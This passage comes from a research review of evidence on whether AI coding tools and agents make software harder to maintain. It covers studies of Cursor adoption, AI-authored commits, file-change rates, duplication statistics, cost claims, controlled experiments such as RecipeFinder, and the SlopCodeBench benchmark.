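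The results depend even more on the choice of statistical method. In an appendix, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other forms of difference-in-differences. With an older method, which can give biased results when projects adopt Cursor at different times, the estimated rise was 18.5% for warnings and 26.0% for complexity. The other method estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averages the results. With this method, there was no significant rise in either measure (−10.5% for warnings and −3.8% for complexity), but there was a significant increase in lines added.

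He and colleagues point out that many of the monthly groups contain fewer than 100 projects, so this method may miss real effects. It also adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption, while their main method adjusts for later changes too. Small groups do not seem to fully explain the disagreement, because the standard error for complexity implies a 95% range from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 41.6%. The researchers advise caution about the quality results. The short-lived burst of speed is better supported, since all three methods show it.

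### What a configuration file reveals

A `.cursorrules` file shows that somebody once set up Cursor for a project. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which also searched for such files, notes that their presence does not show that anyone is actively using the tool. For example, only one contributor out of ten may have tried it for an afternoon. Developers can also use Cursor without adding a file to the project, so some comparison projects may have used it too. Misclassifying projects in either direction would usually make the measured effect too small.

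He and colleagues checked this in 379 adopting projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits. Warnings and complexity rose more in these projects than in the full sample. They also rose more when the researchers counted only months in which somebody had changed the Cursor files. This pattern suggests that the files are related to actual use, although a team working unusually hard might both edit its Cursor files more often and write more complex code.

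Many developers in the comparison projects were already using GitHub Copilot or pasting code from ChatGPT, neither of which leaves a trace in a project. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to how developers ordinarily worked in 2024 and 2025.

### Autonomous agents from 2025

Three of the researchers, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), repeated the study in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* with agents that submit whole pull requests, such as OpenAI's Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request, which is better evidence of use than a configuration file. Most projects adopted agents in the spring and early summer of 2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an AI code editor.

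*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed these projects by whether they contained configuration files for AI tools, such as coding rules for agents. The table compares the average effects in all three studies. The rows for projects with and without configuration files cover only those where agents were the first AI tool.

| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
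|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters | +2.6%* | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Agents as the first AI tool | +36.3% | +76.6% | +17.7% | +34.9% |
| Agents after an AI code editor | +3.1%* | −6.3%* | +19.0%* | +42.9% |
| Agents first, no configuration files | +37.6% | +48.1% | +24.1% | +52.7% |
| Agents first, with configuration files | +27.5% | +68.7% | +14.0% | +26.7% |

\* Not statistically significant.

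Complexity rose in every group, but the speed results differ from those for Cursor. Projects whose first AI tool was an agent were still adding many more lines than expected six months later, even though complexity was up by about 49% in the fifth month. This does not fit well with the idea that technical debt soon cancels out the speed gain. Part of the difference may be that Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent-written pull requests, which excludes teams that tried an agent once and dropped it. That would fit the theory that Cursor's gain faded because people stopped using it, but the requirement also favours busy projects and may exaggerate the gain from agents.

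Projects that already used an AI editor gained almost nothing on average, and in the sixth month they added an estimated 61% fewer lines than expected. But complexity in these projects was unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so the comparison may be unsound. Agarwal and colleagues used the same main method as the Cursor study, so their results do not settle the disagreement between methods.

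The evidence that configuration files make a difference is also weaker than it looks. The complexity estimates of 52.7% and 26.7% are both imprecise, and the gap between them is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Only 3.8% of the agents-first projects with such files had added one before the month they adopted agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge that the teams with files may have been more disciplined or used better models. Every adopter in the Cursor study had a configuration file by definition, and complexity still rose by 41.6%.

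The data on Cursor end in August 2025 and those on autonomous agents in November 2025, so neither covers the agents of December 2026. Within that period, He and colleagues found broadly similar effects in projects that adopted Cursor before its agent appeared and in those that adopted it afterwards. Later models may write simpler code, or they may write so much more of it that total complexity rises faster.

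Repeating the study with current tools will be difficult. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were ubiquitous in its sample of new projects and had built many of them almost entirely. Such projects have no period before adoption to compare against, and similar projects without AI are becoming scarce. Totals for a whole project also cannot show whether the AI-written parts need more work. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed individual files instead in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* and found that developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones.

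## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Some researchers study how AI-written code ages by identifying it when developers merge it (accept it into a project's main code) and then following individual commits or files. Others track how the mix of changes has shifted across many codebases since 2023, regardless of who wrote the code. None of these studies measured the hours or money spent on maintenance, although precise figures for the cost of maintaining AI-written code circulate widely.

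### Faults that arrive with a commit

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 302,579 AI-authored commits in 6,299 public GitHub projects. They searched activity from January 2024 to March 2026 and kept projects with at least 100 stars and some code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They counted a commit as AI-authored if its record named one of five AI tools, for example as the author or in a "co-authored-by" line. About three quarters of the commits came from the six months before the final count, so the results mainly concern the tools of late 2025 and early 2026.

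A commit record is better evidence of AI use than a configuration file, but this sample, like the Cursor projects, probably mixes vibe-coded and AI-assisted code. Liu and colleagues doubt that people thoroughly review everything in projects such as Anthropic's C compiler, where Claude made 3,957 commits within a few weeks.

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the affected files just before and just after the change. They treated warnings in the two versions as the same if they had the same rule, the same message and roughly the same position. Otherwise, if a commit added ten lines at the top of a file, an old warning that moved from line 40 to line 50 would look like one fault fixed and another introduced. They attributed an unmatched warning to the commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.

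One example comes from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. A script paused for a few seconds while a camera started up, and GitHub Copilot replaced the number of seconds with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`. This is usually good practice, because the name explains the number and programmers can change it in one place. But Copilot never defined the constant. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the script started normally and crashed at the pause. More than three weeks later, a maintainer added a line defining the constant as 3.

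Static analysis easily finds this kind of fault because the undefined name appears only after the commit, on a line the commit changed. The script was a performance test, so the fault disabled a check but did not affect anyone's camera. The researchers excluded test files from their counts, so they may not have counted this fault.

The researchers found 484,366 issues. Code smells made up 89.3%, errors that can make a program fail 6.0%, and security issues 4.7%. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was an error handler that catches every kind of error. Unused variables and function arguments came next. Most of the errors that can make a program fail were undefined names, as in librealsense. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and judged 14 to be false alarms.

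The issues were concentrated in a few commits. Only 9.1% of commits introduced any, and those introduced 17.5 each on average. The results for the five tools were as follows:

| Tool | Commits | Commits that introduced an issue | Issues per commit, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 118,012 | 7.5% | 1.30 |
| Devin | 14,302 | 9.4% | 0.89 |
| Cursor | 19,587 | 10.9% | 1.59 |
| Claude | 138,249 | 11.5% | 1.95 |
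| Gemini | 12,429 | 14.8% | 1.39 |

Liu and colleagues warn that these differences may arise because people use the tools for different tasks. The percentages imply an overall rate of 9.9%, but the article gives 9.1% and does not explain the discrepancy.

The study has no human baseline, so it can't show whether AI tools introduce more issues than people do. Liu and colleagues deliberately left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a sample of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code.

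The issues are also only loosely related to change cost. None of the most common ones concerns duplicated logic or coupling between modules, and the researchers say their tools do not cover architectural debt. If an agent had copied the online shop's tax rule into the refund form, the tools would probably not have reported it.

AI-authored commits also fixed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. However, they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

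However, the count of fixes may be too high. The researchers attribute a new issue to a commit only if it is on a changed line, but they count an old issue as fixed whenever they find no match for it afterwards. If a commit inserts several hundred lines above an old issue, the issue may move too far to be matched and be wrongly counted as fixed. Moving code can inflate the counts of both fixed and new issues, because an agent that moves a badly written function to another file appears to fix a code smell in one file and introduce one in the other.

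### How long the faults last

Liu and colleagues then checked whether each issue remained in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) did. In one example, from the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote an error handler that silently ignored every failure to load a file. A fix followed within hours, and its title refers to comments from an AI review tool. In Firecrawl, a program for extracting data from websites, Devin's code passed on a variable that did not exist, and the maintainer removed the error after 42 days. In another project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, which could leave a program waiting forever. The request was still there at the last check.

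The share of such issues that had survived did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 28.2% for those three to six months old, 19.4% for those six to nine months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If maintainers worked steadily through the issues, fewer of the old ones would remain. The figures therefore suggest that most issues either disappear within a few months or stay for a long time. This is not firm evidence, because the age groups come from different projects and different versions of the tools.

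The researchers also counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted or completely rewrote the file, so a resolved issue was not necessarily repaired. An agent that regenerates a whole file clears the file's old issues by this measure, even if it introduces new ones.

The survival rate is uncertain. According to the article's accuracy figures, about half of the 99 issues that two researchers checked by hand had survived, twice the overall rate. The hand-checked issues may have come from only a few commits, so the difference could be due to chance. A few huge commits whose issues mostly disappeared could also be pulling the overall rate down.

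The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Liu and colleagues call this a growing long-term burden. Much of the growth reflects an increase in AI-authored commits.

How much developer time a surviving issue takes up depends on how often people return to the code around it. An unused variable in a file that nobody opens again takes up almost none, while a handler that hides errors in a file that changes every week may take up hours.

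### Files that developers change less often

Sawada and colleagues compared how often developers went back to change AI-written and human-written files. They sampled 508 files that Copilot, Claude, Devin or Cursor had added to 100 popular projects by July 2025, and 508 that people had added to the same projects in the same period. They collected every later change to these files up to the end of January 2026.

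In the first month, the agent-written files received about half as many changes as the human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month. Each change also tended to affect a smaller share of the file. Over the whole period, the agent-written files received only 9% fewer changes, so the early difference overstates the total. An automatic classifier, which is right about 78% of the time, sorted the changes by purpose:

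| Purpose of the change | Agent-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 336 (21.78%) | 256 (15.10%) |
| Refactoring | 219 (14.19%) | 256 (15.10%) |
| Bug fixes | 181 (11.73%) | 284 (16.76%) |
| Documentation | 166 (10.76%) | 275 (16.22%) |
| All changes, including other kinds | 1,543 | 1,695 |

Agent-written files had about one bug fix for every 2.8 files, compared with one for every 1.8 human-written files. This lower rate is evidence against the claim that AI-written code constantly breaks.

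Sawada and colleagues offer several explanations for the low number of changes. The code may be stable and need little correction, it may be little used, or developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand.

Sawada and colleagues counted only changes to the sampled files, so they could not have detected workarounds made in other files. Suppose an agent wrote the shop's refund form and nobody has changed the file for six months. The form may work perfectly, or the shop may have had no refunds. Or a developer may have noticed a rounding error but been afraid to touch the form, and corrected the amount in the monthly report instead. The refund file's history would look the same in all three cases, but in the last one the program has become more entangled, and the only sign of it is a change to a different file.

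Developers added features to the agent-written files more often than to the human-written ones, with 336 changes against 256. This is weak evidence that they did not generally avoid the agent-written files or find them useless. But a few frequently changed files could account for much of the difference, while others were not changed. Sawada and colleagues suggest a less favourable explanation for the added features, that the agents' first versions left out things the projects needed.

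The two groups of files may also have differed from the start, because developers may give agents simpler or less important work. The researchers did not control for this. They also do not mention filtering by file type, so some of the files may be documentation or settings. The comparison supports the view that agent-written files did not need many early repairs, but it does not show that a comparable change takes less work in them.

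People made 83% of the changes to the agent-written files, and agents made 17%. Agents made only 7% of the changes to the human-written files. Sawada and colleagues conclude that people still do most of the maintenance. However, they identified agents by the account name on each commit. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop usually commits under their own name, so agents probably made some of the 83%. The data also end in January 2026, before the sharp rise in agent-drafted pull requests on GitHub.

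### Reuse and duplication since 2023

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Sawada and colleagues measured duplication, which would matter more to the shop's owner than an unused variable. The largest set of figures on it comes from GitClear and GitKraken, two companies that sell tools to software teams. They analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026, about a quarter of them in AI-assisted commits by one measure. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports these changes over the period:

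| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplicated blocks of five or more meaningful lines | +81% |
| Code that hides errors | +47% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Moved code, a sign of refactoring and reuse | −70% |
| Updates to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |

Moved lines indicate reuse because programmers often refactor by moving code to where several parts of the program can call it. A long discount calculation would count as moved if someone took it out of the shop's basket page and put it in a shared function, but as duplicated if an agent left it there and pasted a copy into the checkout. The shop's one-line tax rule would be too short to be counted.

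Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive and the report's author, told LeadDev that AI creates a new package whenever someone asks for something. He also said that AI tends to write code that won't be labelled a defect, so its code never raises an error, however unlikely the input. Maintainers must then work out which error handling has a purpose. This part of the report is consistent with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who found that the most common issue was a handler that catches everything.

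The figures compare one period with another, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. The companies' customers, the age of their projects and the kind of work they do may have changed since 2023. LeadDev calls the starting point "pre-AI", although ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were available by then.

Moved code can also fall as a share of all changes without developers refactoring any less. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, which summarises the company's earlier research, says that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. Suppose a team changes 1,000 lines a month, of which 250 are moved, and then starts using AI, which adds 1,500 new lines a month. If the developers still move 250 lines, the moved share falls from 25% to 10%. This may still be a problem, because the codebase is growing faster than people tidy it. LeadDev's article does not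 make clear whether the 70% fall is in the share or the amount of moved code.

The new figure for duplication, a rise of 81% from 2023 to 2026, is also hard to reconcile with GitClear's previous one. According to LeadDev, GitClear's earlier study of 211 million changed lines found that duplicated blocks of five or more lines became eight times as frequent during 2024 alone. Both figures can be right only if the companies changed their definition or their sample, or if duplication later fell sharply. A study by He and colleagues, which unlike GitClear's had a comparison group, found no significant change in the share of duplicated lines after projects adopted Cursor.

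GitClear has a commercial interest in the subject. Its product page, *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics*, invites customers to find out how much duplication AI assistants and junior developers are adding to their code. In another report, *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, GitClear and GitKraken offer to produce the same data for readers' own teams.

That interest does not make the counts wrong, and GitClear has also published results that favour AI. In January 2026 it reported that heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users, but also nine times as much churn (code that developers soon rewrite or delete). It attributed some of the productivity gap to differences between the developers who used AI heavily and those who did not. Harding also sees signs of levelling off in the latest data, since duplication rose less than before and churn rose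 only somewhat.

### A planned comparison with human fixes

A fairer test would give agents and people the same task in the same codebase. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, September 2026) proposes to do this on a large scale. It is a registered report, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods before collecting results, so despite its title it contains no findings yet.

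The researchers will start from a collection of 450 established open-source projects and some 628,000 reported issues, such as bugs and requests. They will use only fixes from before 2021, which people almost certainly wrote without AI. For each issue, they will restore the code to its state just before the human fix, give an agent the issue description, and ask it to write a fix. They will then run the same static analysis tools on both versions. They expect the agents' fixes to contain more technical debt, and the debt to build up faster from one release to the next.

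This would supply the human baseline that Liu and colleagues lack and remove the problem that developers give agents different work. But the planned models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b and Kimi K2.5, come from March 2026 rankings and will be old by the time the results appear. The researchers will hide each project's history from the agents, but the human fixes may be in the models' training data, since the code has been public for years.

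The part of the plan about long-term growth is weaker. The researchers will calculate how each agent's fix differs from the human one and add up those differences across the project's real history. The agents will not maintain a project from one release to the next, so they will never have to work with their own earlier code. If entanglement grows mainly because agents build on their own shortcuts, this method will miss most of it. Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the differences simply add up, and they call the calculation a first approximation.

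### Claims about money

The most recent cost figures come from a survey that Appian, a maker of software for automating business processes, published in November 2026. The research company Censuswide questioned 200 senior technology and AI leaders at large UK businesses in October. Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026) reports that 79% of them spent at least a tenth of their innovation budget on isolated software, meaning applications built outside the company's integrated systems. Shepherd (2026), in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion*, adds that 96% expected more technical debt. More than half expected to spend at least 20% of the innovation budget on deploying, supporting and maintaining AI-built applications within two years.

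The 79% figure covers spending on developing and integrating isolated software as well as maintaining and repairing it, so it doesn't measure maintenance costs alone. A company that spent 12% of its budget building a new application that worked perfectly would count towards it. The category also isn't limited to AI-written code, since employees were building applications outside official systems long before 2025. The 96% and 20% figures are predictions.

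A result more relevant to maintainability, reported by Business Quarter, is that 71% of the respondents thought AI shortened the time needed to build an application but lengthened the time needed to put it into use. This fits the idea that AI moves work from writing code to testing and integrating it. But the figure is based on respondents' impressions rather than recorded hours, and it covers the period before an application goes into use, while change costs arise afterwards.

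Appian also benefits from bad news about vibe coding. It sells low-code tools, which let people build applications with little programming, and Gartner's *Appian Turns to Modernization as AI-Native Tools Threaten the Low-Code Market* (2026) describes growing pressure from vibe-coding platforms on Appian and other low-code sellers. In Appian's press release *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026), "aloneware" is the company's own word for isolated applications, and Appian sells integrated development as the remedy.

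Much larger estimates appear online. Talvinder (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Hangover*, writes that by its second year, AI-generated code costs four times as much to maintain as human-written code. He credits the estimate to a 2025 analysis by the company Uplevel, but doesn't give the analysis's title or show any data.

The same number appears elsewhere with other origins. The forum post *Our AI-Generated Code Just Hit the 18-Month Wall* describes one team whose maintenance costs quadrupled in 18 months, but it includes no financial records that a reader could check. Quadrupling is a 300% rise, so claims of "4x" and "300%" describe the same increase and do not corroborate each other. The post also attributes a fourfold cost by the second year to a study of 211 million changed lines. That line count comes from GitClear's earlier research, whose published results concern duplication, refactoring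 and churn. The figures beside it on surviving issues come from an outdated version of Liu and colleagues' article, which did not measure costs.

*The Real Cost of AI Code Rot* and Networkers Home's *AI Technical Debt* both repeat the fourfold figure for the second year and add that costs rise by 12% in the first. They derive the 12% from 9% more time on code review, 1.7 times as much testing and twice as much churn. These figures are hard to reconcile with the total. If testing took up 17% of a team's costs, the extra testing alone would account for the whole 12%, leaving nothing for review or churn. Talvinder also gives a figure of 1.7, but as the ratio of major issues in AI-written code to those in human-written code, from an analysis by the company CodeRabbit. Either the meaning of the figure was changed as it was repeated, or the two figures come from different sources.

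None of these pages has data to support a multiplier. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2026) argues more cautiously that AI can increase technical debt when companies quickly add new software to old systems. Its sources include the trade press and the researchers' own economic modelling, so it does not provide a measured multiplier either.

Even a real fourfold rise in a team's maintenance time would not show that AI-written code is harder to change, because the team may have more code to maintain. James Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* illustrates this with assumed numbers. In his model, each month a team spends writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in every year after that. Even if code quality doesn't decline, the team has about 65% of its time left for new work after one year and 12.5% after ten. If AI let the team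 write two months' worth of code in one, and each feature needed as much maintenance as before, a month of coding would lead to 20 days of maintenance in the first year instead of 10.

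## An experiment in which other developers extend AI-assisted code

A more direct test of whether AI makes code harder to change is to have many people make the same change, some in code written with AI and some in code written without it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They had already committed to their hypotheses and methods in a registered report, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024).

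The participants played consultants hired to improve RecipeFinder, a web application of about 2,000 lines of Java in 47 files. Its makers had deliberately written it to a mediocre standard and planted a bug. In phase one, 76 people, 39 of them using an AI assistant and 37 working without one, fixed the bug and added a filter for the total time a meal takes to make. In phase two, 75 new people each received one of the phase-one solutions at random and added a filter for the cost per serving. They had to work without AI.

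The phase-one AI users chose their own tools, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Everyone had instructions to write code that was easy to read and maintain, and a solution counted only if it passed a set of acceptance tests.

### What the second developers achieved

Borg and colleagues measured four outcomes in phase two, including test coverage and perceived productivity. Test coverage is the share of the program's lines that its tests run. Perceived productivity is each person's average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, with ten statements about how the work went.

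| Outcome in phase two | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 minutes (−90 to +38) |
| Mean Code Health | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
| Mean perceived productivity | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The results therefore support neither the researchers' prediction that AI use in phase one would help the next developer nor the fear that it would hinder them.

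A second, Bayesian analysis estimated how inheriting code from a habitual AI user affected completion time, allowing for the first developer's skill in Java and interruptions to the second developer's work. The best estimate was a 12.6% reduction, but the 95% range ran from a 46% reduction to a 33% increase. The probability that AI-assisted code was quicker to extend was 76%. Bayesian analysis starts from an assumption about which effects are likely, and the probability fell below 40% when the researchers started from a pessimistic one.

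Code Health is a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates for each file. A file starts at 10 and loses points for each of more than 25 kinds of code smell. A project's score is the average of its files' scores, weighted by file size. Earlier studies by CodeScene's researchers linked low scores to higher maintenance costs and more defects. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score.

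The score may not be sensitive enough for this experiment. The researchers made it more sensitive than usual, for example by flagging functions at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of 9. But it covered the whole application, and half of the phase-two participants changed four files or fewer, so most of the code they submitted was the same in both groups. Because the score is an average, it can also rise without anyone improving the old code. If someone adds 2,000 lines that score 9.5 to a program of 2,000 lines that scores 8.3, the program's score becomes 8.9. The two AI users who added the most code in phase one, 10,788 and 3,094 lines, also had the two highest scores among the AI users.

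Some differences between the groups appear in the counts of individual smells but not in the averages. Among the people who inherited AI-assisted code, 22 of 40 made an already complex function worse, compared with 11 of 35 in the other group. The AI-assisted search function more often had several paths already, and the cost filter added another. But people with AI-assisted code were also more likely to remove a complex function (8 of 40 against 3 of 35), and they less often used bare numbers and text where a purpose-built type would be clearer. These are small counts from a long list of smells, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

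### Time saved in phase one

The median time to finish phase one was 30.7% shorter for AI users than for the others. Borg and colleagues estimate a larger reduction for habitual users, who strongly agreed that they regularly programmed with AI. The estimate is 55.9% in their abstract and about 60% in their results section, with a range from 31% to 77%.

These savings are weaker evidence than the phase-two results because the researchers did not assign AI at random. They gave the AI task to people who already liked working with AI, partly to discourage participants from breaking the rules. The AI group had more Java beginners and fewer advanced developers than the other group.

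The code of habitual AI users also scored slightly higher on Code Health after someone else had extended it, by an estimated 0.10 points (0.02 to 0.19). The researchers treat this as a possible lasting benefit of AI. But their statistical model compares these users with equally skilled Java developers who worked without AI, so if habitual users were also more careful programmers, the estimate would include the effect of their care. The first developer's skill in Java had a larger estimated effect, of 0.16 points between beginners and advanced developers.

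### What random assignment adds

The projects in the Cursor study may have been about to grow anyway. In phase two of this experiment, by contrast, the researchers randomly assigned each developer someone else's code, so skilled, hurried and careful developers were equally likely to receive AI-assisted code. Everyone made the same change and had to pass the same tests, so the researchers could compare the time spent on it instead of counting lines added.

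Randomisation balanced the groups of developers who extended the code, but not the groups who wrote it. The experiment therefore compares code by people who like AI and used it with code by people who did not use it. The AI group's weaker Java skills may have made its code harder to extend, which could have hidden a benefit of the tools. The researchers adjusted for Java skill, but they relied on participants' ratings of themselves on a three-point scale.

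Dropouts are another possible weakness. Of the 225 people assigned to phase two, only 75 submitted a valid solution. If people gave up because their code was hard to change, the results would leave out the worst cases. There is little sign that this happened more with AI-assisted code. The researchers invited about three people for each phase-one solution, which implies that roughly a third finished in each group.

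### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The registered report set a target of 256 participants, with at least 64 in each phase-two group. Groups of that size would have given the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, conventionally called a medium effect. The actual groups had 40 and 35 participants, which reduced that chance to 57%. The chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, was 17%. The difference had to be about 0.66 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

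Even these figures may be slightly optimistic, because they are calculated as if the 75 results were independent. The participants extended only 51 different solutions, so some of them worked on the same code and faced the same difficulties.

The interval in the table is consistent with AI-assisted code taking 38 minutes longer to extend, over a fifth of the other group's median time. In the break-even model, a much smaller slowdown, just under 2% per feature, was enough to make AI-assisted development more expensive in the end. On a task of this length, that is about three minutes, too small a difference for an experiment of this size to detect.

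Completion times were also noisy. Nearly half the participants took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates. Many spent hours setting up their computers or learning an unfamiliar Java framework. One phase-two participant recorded an hour and a half but thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. Much of the measured time was therefore unrelated to the inherited code, which makes any effect of that code harder to detect.

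### One small application, extended once

RecipeFinder was about an eighth of the size of the average program that Kashif and colleagues generated, and small enough for a newcomer to read in full. It had little room for duplicated code in distant files or hidden connections between modules. It was also extended only once, so faults had no time to build up. In SlopCodeBench, they did build up as agents kept extending their own programs.

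The phase-one code was mostly AI-assisted rather than vibe-coded. The participants were largely professionals who knew the client wanted readable code, and many used AI to complete lines or answer questions. A few came closer to vibe coding, but not enough to analyse separately. One Cursor user reported mainly approving the AI's changes and feeling more like a product manager than a programmer.

The experiment used AI assistants from 2024 and allowed no AI in phase two. Today an agent would probably make the phase-two change as well, and it might have trouble with different things than a human developer would.

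### Agents extending agent-written code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with agents in place of both developers. They started with 1,377 tasks from real projects, each with a known next change, such as a bug fix or a new feature. They deleted the contents of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them until the existing tests passed. This produced two versions of the same program, one with the original human-written functions and one with the agent's. An agent using the same model then attempted the next change in each version, and the researchers used the project's own tests to check whether it had succeeded.

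The researchers tested four models on four collections of tasks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the agent succeeded less often when it built on agent-written code than on human-written code. It did better in three and equally well in one. On the collection with the longest changes, GLM 4.7's success rate was 45.2% with human-written code and 32.0% with its own. GPT-5's rates were nearly equal, at 39.0% and 39.8% respectively. Averaged over the models, the success rate with agent-written code was about 4 percentage points lower for bug fixes and 8 lower for refactoring.

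Changes in how the code handled errors or unusual input predicted where agent-written code would cause a failure, but cyclomatic complexity and similar measures did not. Suppose the online shop's original tax function stops with an error if it does not recognise a country, while an agent's version returns a tax of zero. Both pass the tests if no test uses an unknown country. If the next change relies on the error to stop an order, it will work with the original function and fail with the agent's version. However, Patel and colleagues could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such differences.

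The comparison may favour human-written code. The tests for the next change came from projects whose developers had built on the human version, so the tests may require details, such as a particular type of error, that the agent could not have known. The models may also have seen the human version in training. Each model attempted each task only once per version, and even the newest of the four models are now well behind the best available. Like the RecipeFinder experiment, this one covered only one further change.

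Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether static-analysis warnings affect a coding agent's work. They used agents to make a messier version of each of three clean programs and a cleaner version of each of three messy ones, without changing what the programs did. In one pair, the clean version had 94 SonarQube warnings and the messy one had 2,825. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

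The agent passed the tests equally often on both copies. On the cleaner copies it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube and would have preferred a larger benefit. The results suggest that large differences in warnings add only modestly to the cost of an agent's next change. But the two copies in each pair shared the same architecture, so the experiment did not test the effect of coupling between modules.

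### What the original author still understands

Every phase-two developer in *Echoes of AI* was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped to write it. The experiment therefore could not detect whether the original author no longer understood the program, which Naur would have considered the most serious loss.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, looked for this loss in 54 computer science students, who built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half of the students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, and the researchers assigned them at random.

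The agent users produced more accurate programs in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started with more complete programs. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse. That adjustment is open to doubt, because a student who wrote an equally good first version without an agent was probably a stronger programmer, and a 12-question quiz could only partly control for that difference in skill.

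Understanding was lowest among students who pasted the task description into an agent and accepted its edits automatically, which is close to vibe coding. These students may also have been less interested in the task.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 participants, including students and experienced developers. Each participant wrote one short Java function alone and another with a chat model, Qwen3-32B, then searched both functions for errors that the researchers had planted. On average, participants worked 20% faster in the code they had written alone and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

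Both experiments tested people in the same session in which they produced the code. Developers also forget code they wrote by hand, so the gap in understanding may be smaller when someone requests a change months later.

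## SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

The RecipeFinder experiment and the study of agent-rewritten functions each measured a single further change. *SlopCodeBench*, by Gabriel Orlanski, Devjeet Roy and colleagues, follows agents through a series of changes to programs they wrote themselves. An agent builds each of 36 programs from scratch and then extends it in three to eight steps called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The May 2026 version of the article reports results for 15 models.

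At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its files from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only what is visible from outside the program, such as its commands, inputs and outputs. It prescribes no functions, files or modules, so the agent chooses the structure and has to build on it later. The agent sees some examples in the specification, but not the tests or their results.

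This is close to vibe coding because nobody reads the code, although a vibe coder would try out the program and report errors. The standard prompt also didn't call for good design. It instructed the agent to "Implement a program that 100% solves the specification" and added that the agent need do nothing else.

The researchers wrote the problems by hand because real pull requests mix new features with too many unrelated changes to provide a clean series of steps, according to Orlanski. He was speaking in an interview, also titled *SlopCodeBench*, with Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark.

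### The code-search problem

In one problem, the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of texts, such as any number followed by "px"). The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, which is easy because text search works the same way in any language and the tool mainly needs a longer list of file types.

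The third checkpoint adds search by structure. For example, the rule `$X == $X` should match code that compares something with itself, such as `total == total`, but not `total == price`. `$X` may also stand for a long expression containing brackets. To handle such rules reliably, the tool has to parse each file into a tree of expressions, a step that text search does not need.

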